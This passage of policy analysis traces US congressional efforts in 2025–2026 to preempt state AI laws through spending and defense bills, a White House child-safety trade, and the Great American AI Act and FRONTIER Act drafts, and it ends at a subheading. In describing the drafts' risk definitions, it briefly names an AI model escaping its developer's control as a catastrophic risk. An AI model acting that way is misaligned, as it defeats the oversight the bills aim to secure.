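### What happened when temporary preemption expired

Congress made both temporary measures permanent, the one on credit reporting after seven years and the one on internet taxes after more than seventeen. This history is directly relevant to the three-year freezes on state AI laws that members of Congress proposed in 2026, such as the draft that Roll Call covered in June.

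Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and at least one other is a counterexample. In 1980, when interest rates were extraordinarily high, a banking law suspended state interest-rate ceilings on large business and farm loans for three years, and let states opt out. The suspension ended on schedule in 1983. By then market rates had fallen sharply, so lenders had less need for it.

That contrast suggests that it matters whether the companies that benefit from preemption will still want it when it expires, and AI developers very probably will. By then they will have had several years to build their products around one set of rules, while state legislatures will have had little reason to write laws they could not enforce. When the internet tax ban lapsed in 2003, a state that started taxing access had to expect that Congress would take the money away, which Congress did by backdating the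 extension.

An expiry date can still help opponents of preemption, because supporters have to return to Congress to keep preemption in place. Consumer groups got free credit reports out of such a negotiation in 2003. On that evidence, a three-year freeze on state AI laws is more likely to lead to a second negotiation over federal rules than to a return of state power. Opponents would negotiate from a stronger position if the clause also kept existing state laws in force, because they would lose less if the talks failed.

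### AI riders in the fiscal 2026 and 2027 bills

No known rider in the spending bills for fiscal 2026 or 2027 would itself override state AI laws. The known AI riders came from Democrats, who wanted to protect state laws from President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025.

The *States' Right to Regulate AI Act* (Markey, 2025) would bar the use of federal funds to implement, administer or enforce Trump's AI executive order. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 17 December with ten cosponsors, none of them Republican. He promised to push for a vote on it "as part of any appropriations legislation" (Axios, *Senate Dems fight back on Trump's AI order*, 2025). He also filed it as an amendment to a spending package that the Senate expected to take up in January (Casper, *New Senate Bill Would Halt Federal Funding for Trump's AI Executive Order*, 2026; Office of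 Senator Peter Welch, *Welch Joins Legislation to Block Trump's Illegal Executive Order*, 2026).

There is no sign that the Senate voted on the amendment. The American Institute of Physics page *States' Right to Regulate AI Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on the separate bill after its introduction. Any senator could probably also have objected under Rule XVI that the amendment was general legislation, because it covered all federal money and had no end date.

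Representative Maxine Waters, a California Democrat, wrote a narrower version for H.R. 7006. Her *Amendment to the Financial Services and General Government and National Security* (Waters, 2026) would have barred the use of that act's money "to preempt State law with respect to the regulation of artificial intelligence". This was an ordinary one-year limit. The Rules Committee allowed two other amendments on the floor, one to cut money for two federal judges' staff and the other to cut money for the National Endowment for Democracy. Democrats on the committee forced votes on six of the amendments it had excluded, but not on this one.

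The Waters amendment would have covered the Federal Communications Commission, which had instructions under the executive order. It would not have covered the Justice Department's task force or the Commerce Department's broadband grants, which get their money from a different bill. Because the amendment used the word "preempt", an agency that sued a state could also have argued that it was only asking a court to apply existing federal law.

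Republicans who want a preemption rider would need Democratic votes for it in the Senate, and the fiscal 2026 negotiations suggest those votes are hard to get. Republicans sought more than 140 policy riders in one package, which included the Commerce and Justice bill, and the final text contained none of them, according to the Office of Representative Bobby Scott's *Democrats Eliminate Every Single Extreme Republican Policy Rider from Appropriations Package*. Democrats chose what to count as a rider, so the figure is partisan. Congress did enact some much less divisive AI provisions for fiscal 2026. Akin's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions in Five-Bill Spending Package* lists, for example, a report to Congress on AI and other military technologies that the United States is developing with Australia and Britain.

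The House Appropriations Committee took up the fiscal 2027 Commerce and Justice bill on 13 May 2026. None of the first 17 votes in the committee's *Full Committee Votes* (2026) mentions AI, although three were on striking sections that the record identifies only by number. The only one of the 17 amendments to pass would stop law-enforcement and intelligence agencies from using the bill's money to buy data about Americans from third parties. Republicans control the committee, but several joined the Democrats to adopt the amendment by 32 votes to 25.

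By the summer, the committee had approved all twelve bills, but the full House had passed only three, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *House FY 2027 Appropriations Would Increase Spending Topline by $162 Billion*. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and are due to take control in January 2027. Their committee chairs could then include a limit like Waters's in the first draft of a spending bill. If Congress passed the bill with that limit, President Trump would have to accept the limit or veto the agencies' funding.

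## The annual defense bill

After the Senate removed the AI moratorium from the budget bill in July 2025, House Republican leaders tried to put a preemption clause in the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress has passed an NDAA every year since 1961, and members use it for many measures that have little to do with the armed forces. According to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026), most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has been done through the NDAA. The NDAA also had an advantage over the budget bill for supporters of preemption, because if they got the clause into the final text, opponents would have no separate vote in which to strike it.

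### How Congress writes the defense bill

The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each write a version of the bill, usually by early summer, and their members can propose amendments when the committee meets to finish its text. Amendments on military subjects have the best chance at this stage. If the House committee takes up a subject that belongs to another committee, such as state regulation of AI, that other committee can demand to consider the bill too, so the Armed Services chair usually keeps such text out.

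The House majority's leaders can allow or block an unrelated clause when they set the terms of debate on a bill. In July 2026 the House adopted terms that attached the SAVE America Act, a voter-ID bill, to the defense bill before it went to the Senate, as Lee reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). Members who object have to vote down the terms, which members of the majority party seldom do.

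Senators can write amendments on any subject, but a vote on one normally requires every senator's consent, so the leaders agree on a short list in advance. The Senate took up its fiscal 2026 bill under such an agreement, and the Congressional Record shows Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky then calling up an amendment by number. Most successful amendments don't get their own vote. The committee's chair and its senior minority member, who manage the bill on the floor, gather the amendments that neither party objects to into one package, the manager's amendment. A determined senator can usually keep an amendment out of the package by objecting to it in private.

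The leaders of the two committees then negotiate a final text. In 2025 and 2026 they were the Republican chairs, Roger Wicker of Mississippi and Mike Rogers of Alabama, and the senior Democrats, Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Adam Smith of Washington. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce addressed its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to these four. The committee leaders and party leaders work in private, and can add a clause that neither chamber has approved or drop one that a chamber has. For example, the Senate voted 77 to 20 for a fiscal 2026 bill that contained a broad housing measure, the ROAD to Housing Act. The Senate Banking Committee celebrated the measure's passage in *Scott Advances Housing, National Security, and Supply Chain Wins in NDAA*, but the final text of the defense bill left it out.

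The four negotiators usually want approval from both parties on the relevant committees in each chamber before they include a clause outside military policy. For AI preemption, those committees included Senate Commerce, whose senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, had led the fight against the moratorium that summer. Party leaders can overrule a committee that refuses, but a refusal gives the negotiators an easy reason to leave the clause out.

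Once the four agree, the text is almost impossible to change. The House put the finished fiscal 2026 bill into S. 1071, a Senate bill about disinterring one man's remains from a veterans' cemetery. The Senate then debated a motion to accept the House's amendment, according to the Congressional Record. Using a bill the Senate had already passed removes several steps where opponents could delay it. In theory, senators can still propose changes, but the majority leader normally fills the few available slots with placeholder amendments, and any real change would send the bill back to the House shortly before the holidays. After 60 senators vote to end debate, the Senate accepts or rejects the whole text.

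Separate spending bills fund the Pentagon, so it would stay open if the defense bill failed. But authority for some military bonuses and construction would lapse, and Congress would end its streak of passing the bill every year, which members of both parties are proud of. This puts pressure on Congress to pass the bill, though less than the threat of a shutdown would. It also makes the four negotiators cautious, since a fight over someone else's clause could block the bill they have worked on all year.

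### The attempt of November and December 2025

When House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana tried to add AI preemption to the fiscal 2026 defense bill in November 2025, neither chamber's version contained it, as MacKenzie notes in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Both chambers had finished their floor votes, so he could add it only through the closed talks. By 19 November, Republicans were again "shopping language" to other members, according to Quinlan (2025) in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

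President Trump urged Congress that month to block state AI laws and suggested doing so in the defense bill. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, led the final push with the support of Republican congressional leaders. Insurance Journal reported that Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state rules.

Supporters could also cite an estimate from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion from 2026 to 2035 (S&P Global, 2025). The association expected the savings to come from cheaper procurement and tax revenue from AI-driven growth. The savings average $60 billion a year, but most of the state laws were narrow, so the estimate depends heavily on how much growth the association thought those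 laws would prevent.

Nobody published the clause. MacKenzie wrote that Scalise had released neither the text nor any outline of its scope or length. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (Belanger, 2025) described it as a ten-year ban, but that figure may come from the summer's moratorium. Several drafts seem to have existed. Insurance Journal reported that the provision would have halted state efforts to hold companies responsible for harm from AI products, and that some of the proposals in circulation would have replaced those efforts with a narrow set of federal standards. On 2 December, two days before the expected release of the full bill, Adams (2025) still did not know the wording. *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA*, Adams's article in the conservative Daily Signal, warned that the clause might make many state child-protection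 laws moot.

This secrecy probably hurt the clause's sponsors as well as its opponents. In June, lawyers had used the published text of the Blackburn–Cruz compromise to show how it could undo its own exceptions. In November, opponents had no text to analyze, but Scalise also had no savings clause to show Republicans who were worried about children's safety. Opponents could assume the worst, and after the summer they had some reason to do so.

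Members of both parties opposed the clause. Lawmakers on the defense committees of both chambers did not want it in their bill, and Belanger notes that some Republicans elsewhere in Congress opposed it too. On 2 December Senate Majority Leader John Thune said the White House was looking for something that "preserves states' rights", but that both sides were "kind of dug in". Democrats Reed and Smith had a say in the talks, and the final text needed Democratic votes in the Senate, where every Democrat had voted in July to strike the earlier moratorium.

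Scalise gave up the same day, telling reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but that Republicans were still looking at others, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). By 5 December, the White House was again considering an executive order it had floated in November, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). Trump signed one the following week. The negotiators released the defense bill without a moratorium on 7 December (Quinlan, *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill*). The Senate passed it 77 to 20 on 17 December, and Trump signed it the next day.

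The bill got 77 votes in the Senate, 17 more than it needed to overcome a filibuster. By the earlier formula, adding preemption would have defeated the bill there only if it had lost a net 18 votes as a result. That might have happened, given Democrats' opposition to preemption, but no one tested it because the clause failed in negotiations, as the driverless-car bill had in 2018.

Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* suggested that this loss might be a bigger blow to the industry than the one in July. That is plausible, because the sponsors had the president's open support, did not have to satisfy the Byrd rule and were protected from a vote to strike the clause, yet they could not get it into the bill. But members never had to vote on the clause, and many Republicans who let it drop may have objected only to its timing or to the choice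 of bill. The remark about the "best place" left room for another attempt, and the White House made one in 2026 when it offered to trade preemption for online-safety laws.

### AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act

According to Kraus, the act that became law without preemption is 1,259 pages long and has a title devoted to AI and other emerging technologies. Its main safety provisions are instructions to the Defense Department.

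Section 1533 of the act gave the Secretary of Defense until June 2026 to set up a team, drawn from several parts of the department, to assess and oversee AI models. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), the team has until June 2027 to finish a framework for the models that the Pentagon develops or buys, with performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and principles for ethical use. The act also created an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials to write policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI and reducing its risks. The committee's remit includes artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work. LawAI counts both measures among the act's most notable AI provisions.

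A developer whose model fails the Pentagon's tests may lose a sale, but it breaks no law and can keep selling the same model to other customers. The tests could still help the public if a company fixes a flaw in a model that it also sells outside the military. How much they help depends on standards that the Pentagon has until June 2027 to finish.

The final bill also included provisions that applied outside the Pentagon, among them two Senate Banking Committee priorities, the FIGHT China Act and an extension of the Defense Production Act, according to the committee's *Chairman Scott Celebrates Key Banking Committee National Security Wins* (2025). The FIGHT China Act restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI and other technologies with military uses. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, matters to AI safety because President Biden used it in 2023 to make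 developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The extension preserved a power that a later president could use, though it imposed no new reporting duty on AI companies.

The final text left out the Senate's GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia lobbied to have the measure removed, with the White House's support. In the same few weeks, the White House failed to get another AI clause into the bill. This difference makes sense because nearly all the negotiators must agree to add a clause, whereas an objection from someone they cannot ignore is enough to remove one.

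### The fiscal 2027 bill

The next year's bill met opposition over the war in Iran. The House committee approved its version on 4 June 2026 after heated debates about the war and other subjects, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). In mid-July, Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version because of the war. A week later, the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed.

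In mid-October Cooper and Burke were comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's text, so the Senate had apparently not passed a version by then. In several recent years the Senate never finished its own bill, and the four leaders worked from the committee's text and a manager's amendment that the full Senate had not adopted. As of 4 December 2026 they had not released the final fiscal 2027 text, although Faisal, citing Bloomberg, wrote that it could appear within days. Everything below about its contents is therefore provisional.

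There is no public sign that anyone tried to add general AI preemption to the fiscal 2027 bill. Supporters focused that year on the Obernolte–Trahan draft and the proposed trade for online-safety laws. A quiet attempt is possible, since the 2025 clause never had a public text, and the negotiators could still add a clause before they publish. But it would be a strange year to choose, because the bill passed the House by four votes, had already stalled in the Senate, and lacked the spare support that a disputed clause needs.

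#### Chip exports

Supporters of chip controls did much better than they had in 2025. By mid-July 2026 they were moving to put three bills aimed at China into the defense bill, and Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Faisal describes the terms as they stood on 4 December:

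- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and their equivalents to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese companies that use such chips remotely in foreign data centers, and gives Congress 30 days to block export licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
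- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, and give allied countries 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

Measures can also change during the talks. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have banned companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. Negotiators softened the rule to require American permission instead.

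The bills had support from conservatives as well as from Democrats such as Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts. In August three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, wrote to Scalise and House Speaker Mike Johnson to demand that they pass all three bills, according to *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026). The letter was part of a campaign to attach AI measures to the defense bill, as Scalise himself had tried to do a year earlier.

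In November, members of both parties began to press harder for controls in the year-end bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Licensing records released that month showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, though none had shipped by then.

Tiahrt (2026) opposed the additions in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, arguing that they would harm the American chip industry. The administration was not enthusiastic either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act partly avoids that dispute because it bans Blackwell-class chips but leaves the older H200 to case-by-case licensing,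 in which Congress can intervene.

The Senate Banking Committee has jurisdiction over export controls. Its chair, Tim Scott of South Carolina, first signaled his support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quoted Politico. According to Faisal, House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures and needed only Scott's approval.

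In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65 percent. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants more military spending and money for the war. West is probably right, though Trump did veto the defense bill in December 2020, partly because Congress had refused to add a repeal of Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Congress overrode the veto within ten days without adding the repeal.

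#### Child exploitation, antitrust and military AI

The manager's amendment to the Senate bill includes a measure by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. It would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that deliberately or recklessly aided the abuse. It would also penalize some platforms for not reporting child sexual abuse material on their sites. On 17 November Durbin, who retires in January, was urging Congress to pass the defense bill partly because of this measure, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). The measure's inclusion suggests that it had broad support among senators, but it does not bind the House negotiators, and its fate was still undecided in early December.

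Less is public about a proposed antitrust exemption. Competitors who agree to hold back a product can be sued for restraining trade, and AI companies could face that risk if, for example, they agreed not to release new models until each had passed a shared safety test. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defense legislation earlier in 2026. The article connected the effort to the growing debate over AI safety. As of 4 December, it was unclear whether the final text would include the exemption. Such an exemption would make cooperation on safety less risky but would not require it.

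The bill's limits on military AI have attracted less lobbying. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision to ensure that humans keep authority over the use of lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). A Pentagon directive already calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but unlike a statute, it can be rewritten by a defense secretary without Congress. The fiscal 2027 committee texts also cover the purchase of AI and the AI capabilities of adversaries, according to LawAI. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still asking Congress to include robust limits in the bill.

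### Which AI safety provisions the defense bill can carry

| Provision | Whom it mainly affects | Bill | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model assessment framework | Pentagon | 2026 | Law |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Pentagon | 2026 | Law |
| FIGHT China Act | Investors | 2026 | Law |
| GAIN AI Act | Chipmakers | 2026 | Dropped from final text |
| Preemption of state AI laws | States and AI companies | 2026 | Never in either chamber's bill |
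| Three chip-control bills | Makers of chips and chipmaking tools | 2027 | Leaders agreed to include them |
| Human authority over lethal force | Pentagon | 2027 | Pending |
| Lawsuits over child exploitation | Online platforms | 2027 | Pending in manager's amendment |
| Antitrust exemption | AI companies | 2027 | Unclear |

Provisions on the Pentagon's own use of AI are the easiest to pass. The Armed Services Committees can write them without asking another committee, and few companies will spend much to stop the department from testing what it buys. Export controls are harder because they need the cooperation of other committees and cost large companies money. But Congress takes up a defense bill every year, so the sponsors who lost in 2025 could try again in 2026 with stronger measures and better timing.

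Neither year's bill is known to contain a general safety duty for companies that develop AI for the public, such as a requirement to report serious incidents. The Senate Commerce Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee would have to approve such a duty, and their members have not agreed on what federal AI rules should say. The duty is also less related to defense than chip sales to China are, so the four negotiators would have less reason to fight for it.

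The Hawley–Durbin measure complicates this explanation, because it has nothing to do with the military and would expose civilian technology companies to new legal risks. Its subject is narrow, it has sponsors from both parties, and almost no senator wants to defend a platform that recklessly facilitates child abuse. If it survives, sponsors of AI duties will have a precedent, though mainly for duties that address a harm voters already recognize.

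The defense bill is therefore a poor place to trade state AI laws for federal ones. Suppose Scalise had succeeded in 2025 and the clause had overridden rules in the fictional state of Jefferson requiring incident reports and outside audits. The nearest federal substitute in the same act would have been the Pentagon's assessment framework. A developer with no military contracts would no longer have had to report incidents or pass an audit, and even a military supplier would have answered only to the Pentagon.

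When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues, and will take over the Armed Services and Commerce committees in both chambers. They will be able to keep preemption out of the fiscal 2028 bill and could write duties for AI developers into the first draft. To pass those duties, they would need about four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

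## Trading preemption for federal AI and child-safety rules

When Republicans tried to override state AI laws in 2025, they offered few federal rules in return. In 2026 supporters of preemption began to offer more. The White House offered to support laws on children's online safety in exchange for a three-year block on state AI regulation. Separately, a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted federal audit and incident-reporting requirements for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

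### How a trade can go wrong

In such a trade, AI companies and the White House would get a single national set of AI rules. Parents' groups have wanted a federal online-safety law for years, performers want protection against digital imitations, and AI safety groups want outside checks on developers. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption will require a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

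Preemption in such a bargain needs no staff or budget to work. From the day it takes effect, a company that a state sues under a displaced law can cite the federal statute as a defense. But a federal audit rule does nothing until an agency has written regulations, found qualified auditors and shown that it will sue companies that refuse audits. The agency can miss its deadlines, Congress can underfund it, and a later administration can decline to enforce the rule. In each case, the states would still be unable to act.

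Courts can also strike down the federal rules in such a trade and leave the preemption in force. In 1996, Congress put two measures on internet content into a large telecommunications bill. One made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. The other, Section 230, shielded websites from liability and overrode inconsistent state laws. Within 17 months, the Supreme Court had struck down the main indecency provisions under the First Amendment in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), but Section 230 remained in force. The comparison with an AI trade isn't exact, because the two measures began as rival approaches to the same problem.

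Congress could guard against this by specifying that preemption ends if a court strikes down the federal duties, or that it doesn't begin until those duties take effect. Without such a clause, courts usually remove only the unconstitutional part of a statute and leave the rest in force.

### The White House package of June 2026

On 20 March 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework setting out its terms. The administration asked for preemption along with protections for children and creative workers, and advised against creating a new federal body to regulate AI. It was thus willing to accept federal rules on some harms that voters already recognized, but wanted little new oversight of how companies build their models.

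By June its negotiators were discussing a specific exchange with senators. As Stan reported, Congress would block state AI regulation for three years and pass three other measures:

- The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would require online platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from harms such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it.
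- The NO FAKES Act would let people sue over unauthorized digital copies of themselves.
- A federal age-verification rule would require some online services to check how old their users are.

Senator Marsha Blackburn was leading work on the text. She was an obvious choice because the package offered the federal protections she had demanded in 2025 and would block state AI laws for less than the five years in her abandoned compromise with Senator Ted Cruz.

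Free-speech groups objected. They have long argued that KOSA would lead platforms worried about lawsuits to remove lawful posts on subjects such as sexuality or mental health. They also say age checks can force adults to hand over identification before reading or watching something legal. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law for pornography sites in 2025, so a narrow federal rule might survive. A rule covering ordinary social media would be more vulnerable, and federal judges have blocked several state laws of that kind.

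The package also would have offset some of the protections it removed with benefits for other people. In the fictional state of Jefferson, which requires audits of AI developers, parents would have gained a federal right to safer social media for their children, but nobody would have audited the developers for three years. A senator who mainly cared about children could reasonably have accepted that deal, but one who mainly cared about AI that helps build biological weapons would have gained almost nothing.

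The negotiations produced no law. Combining the measures may have made them harder to pass, because both free-speech groups and defenders of state AI laws opposed the package. By November, supporters of child safety also had less reason to accept preemption, because senators were trying to pass one of the child-safety measures in the defense bill without it.

### Preemption inside the child-safety bills

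Some of the child-safety bills would override state laws themselves, so a trade could preempt state law twice.

The Senate's version of KOSA overrides a state law only where the two conflict, and it lets states give minors more protection. Representative Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, introduced a House version in December 2025 that would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions. The Supreme Court read very similar words broadly in the case about tobacco deliveries in Maine. The House version also replaces the general duty of care with a requirement that platforms have reasonable policies against a list of specific harms. It could therefore replace a state's law with a weaker federal one, and its preemption has no three-year limit.

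The NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in the Senate in 2025, would override state claims over digital replicas but generally preserve claims under state laws that existed by 2 January 2025. Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act would meet that deadline. The bill would generally not preserve claims under a similar state law passed today, although it makes exceptions for some laws on sexual and election-related replicas.

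The value of the June package to a children's group depended heavily on which version of KOSA it included. Blackburn sponsors the Senate version, but the House would have had to agree to the final text.

### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026, six days before news of the White House package broke. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. The draft built on the work of a bipartisan House task force on AI, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors asked for comments before introducing a formal bill.

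#### Safety duties

Unlike the White House package, the draft offered federal duties on the same subject as the state laws it would displace. Rep. Lori Trahan's office described it in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) as raising the leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers to a national standard. LawAI likewise compared the draft's transparency and incident-reporting rules to those in California and New York.

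The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) places most of its duties on companies that have trained a "frontier model", which it defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

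A developer would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. Such incidents include the theft of a model or a failure of its safety measures. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

Developers above the $500 million line would also need a review twice a year by an "independent verification organization", a private body that CAISI licenses. The reviewers would check whether the company was following its plan and whether the plan was good enough. The second check is valuable because a company can comply perfectly with a weak plan. But the draft defines an acceptable plan as one under which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent reviewers could disagree completely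 about that, because they would have to weigh the value of a very useful product against a small chance of mass death.

The fine for a violation could reach $1 million a day. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the reports and could sue to enforce the federal rules, so that, in the words of Trahan's office, "the federal government isn't a single point of failure". But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, a judge would have to pause the state's case, even if the federal government pursued its own suit halfheartedly.

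The draft would not have given any agency the power to suspend a dangerous model. A judge could have ordered a developer to follow the reporting and audit rules, but a developer that followed them could still have released a model its reviewers thought unsafe. CAISI would instead have told Congress, starting in 2028, what legal powers it lacked.

#### Expiry after three years

Preemption, the transparency duties and the audits would all have ended three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Trahan's office argued that the time limit on preemption would force Congress to stay engaged. Ending preemption and the federal duties together was fairer than letting only the duties expire, but the two would not have started on the same date.

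Suppose the draft had become law on 1 January 2027. Jefferson would have lost its audit rule that day. CAISI would have had until 30 June to set up an incident-reporting system, and developers would have had until 1 January 2028 to publish their plans and hire licensed reviewers. Everything would have lapsed on 1 January 2030. In exchange for a three-year block, the public would have had two years of federal audits, or less if CAISI was late in licensing reviewers. To reduce that risk, the draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, which had been getting about $15 million, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

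The whistleblower protection had no expiry date. Employees and contractors who faced retaliation for reporting a violation of federal AI law could have gotten their jobs back and recovered twice their lost pay. But once the safety duties expired, the protection would have covered reports about far fewer federal AI requirements.

#### Other provisions

The 269-page draft was itself a package of measures, including a renewal of the Cybersecurity Act of 2015 until 2035. That law lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Roll Call reported that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency had helped delay a long-term renewal. The renewal was unrelated to state AI laws, but it gave members worried about hacking another reason to vote for the bill.

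The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists other provisions of the draft that might have attracted support from labor, law enforcement and conservatives concerned about censorship. Employers who cited AI as a substantial factor in a mass layoff would have had to say so in their advance notices. People who used AI to commit fraud would have faced higher penalties, and the Commerce Department would have studied whether government pressure leads AI companies to restrict speech.

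#### Reactions to the draft

The draft Great American AI Act won over few of the groups it was meant to attract. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the commission's complaint that the draft did not "meet the enormity" of its task. McGuireWoods also advised most companies that use AI not to overestimate the draft, because it was mainly about frontier developers.

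Safety groups differed more in emphasis than in conclusion. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought its protections too weak to justify preemption. LawAI wanted Congress to fix the draft.

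Developers didn't unite behind the draft bill either. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance yet for significant federal action but reported opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labor. The White House had been skeptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Two days before the draft's release, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

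ArentFox Schiff found that many observers doubted the draft would get through committee. Trahan was more hopeful, saying on 9 June that "something needs to happen this year" (Bloomberg Government, *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says*, 2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the same six sponsors, three from each party, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presented it as a product of the June framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner noted in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the bill covers only one part of the earlier draft. It leaves out the renewal of the cybersecurity law, the layoff notices and the whistleblower protection, so anyone who had liked the draft for those provisions had less reason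 to support the bill. But the sponsors strengthened several of the safety duties and added a power to stop a model.

#### Which companies need which audits

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) separates two questions that the June draft assigned to one reviewer. Every "large" frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it is following its own safety plan. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no license. Only a "very large" developer must also have a licensed organization assess, at least every six months, whether the plan is good enough.

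Under the FRONTIER Act, a company is large if it has taken in more than $50 million over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is very large if it has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Counting spending brings in new companies that have raised a lot of money but sold little. For example, a laboratory with $300 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would not have needed an audit under the June draft, but it would need one every year under the FRONTIER Act. A company with $2 billion in revenue, half of it in the past year, and $6 billion in spending would have needed a licensed review under the June draft, but would now need only the simpler yearly audit.

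A very large developer would have 14 days to answer a reviewer's recommendations and 30 days to report to the Commerce Department. It would have to publish the review, with sensitive parts blacked out, but it would not have to adopt the recommendations unless the department's regulations required it. Bad publicity might persuade a company that sells to banks and hospitals to adopt them anyway, but it probably wouldn't persuade one that feared falling behind a competitor.

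#### Faster reports on fewer kinds of incident

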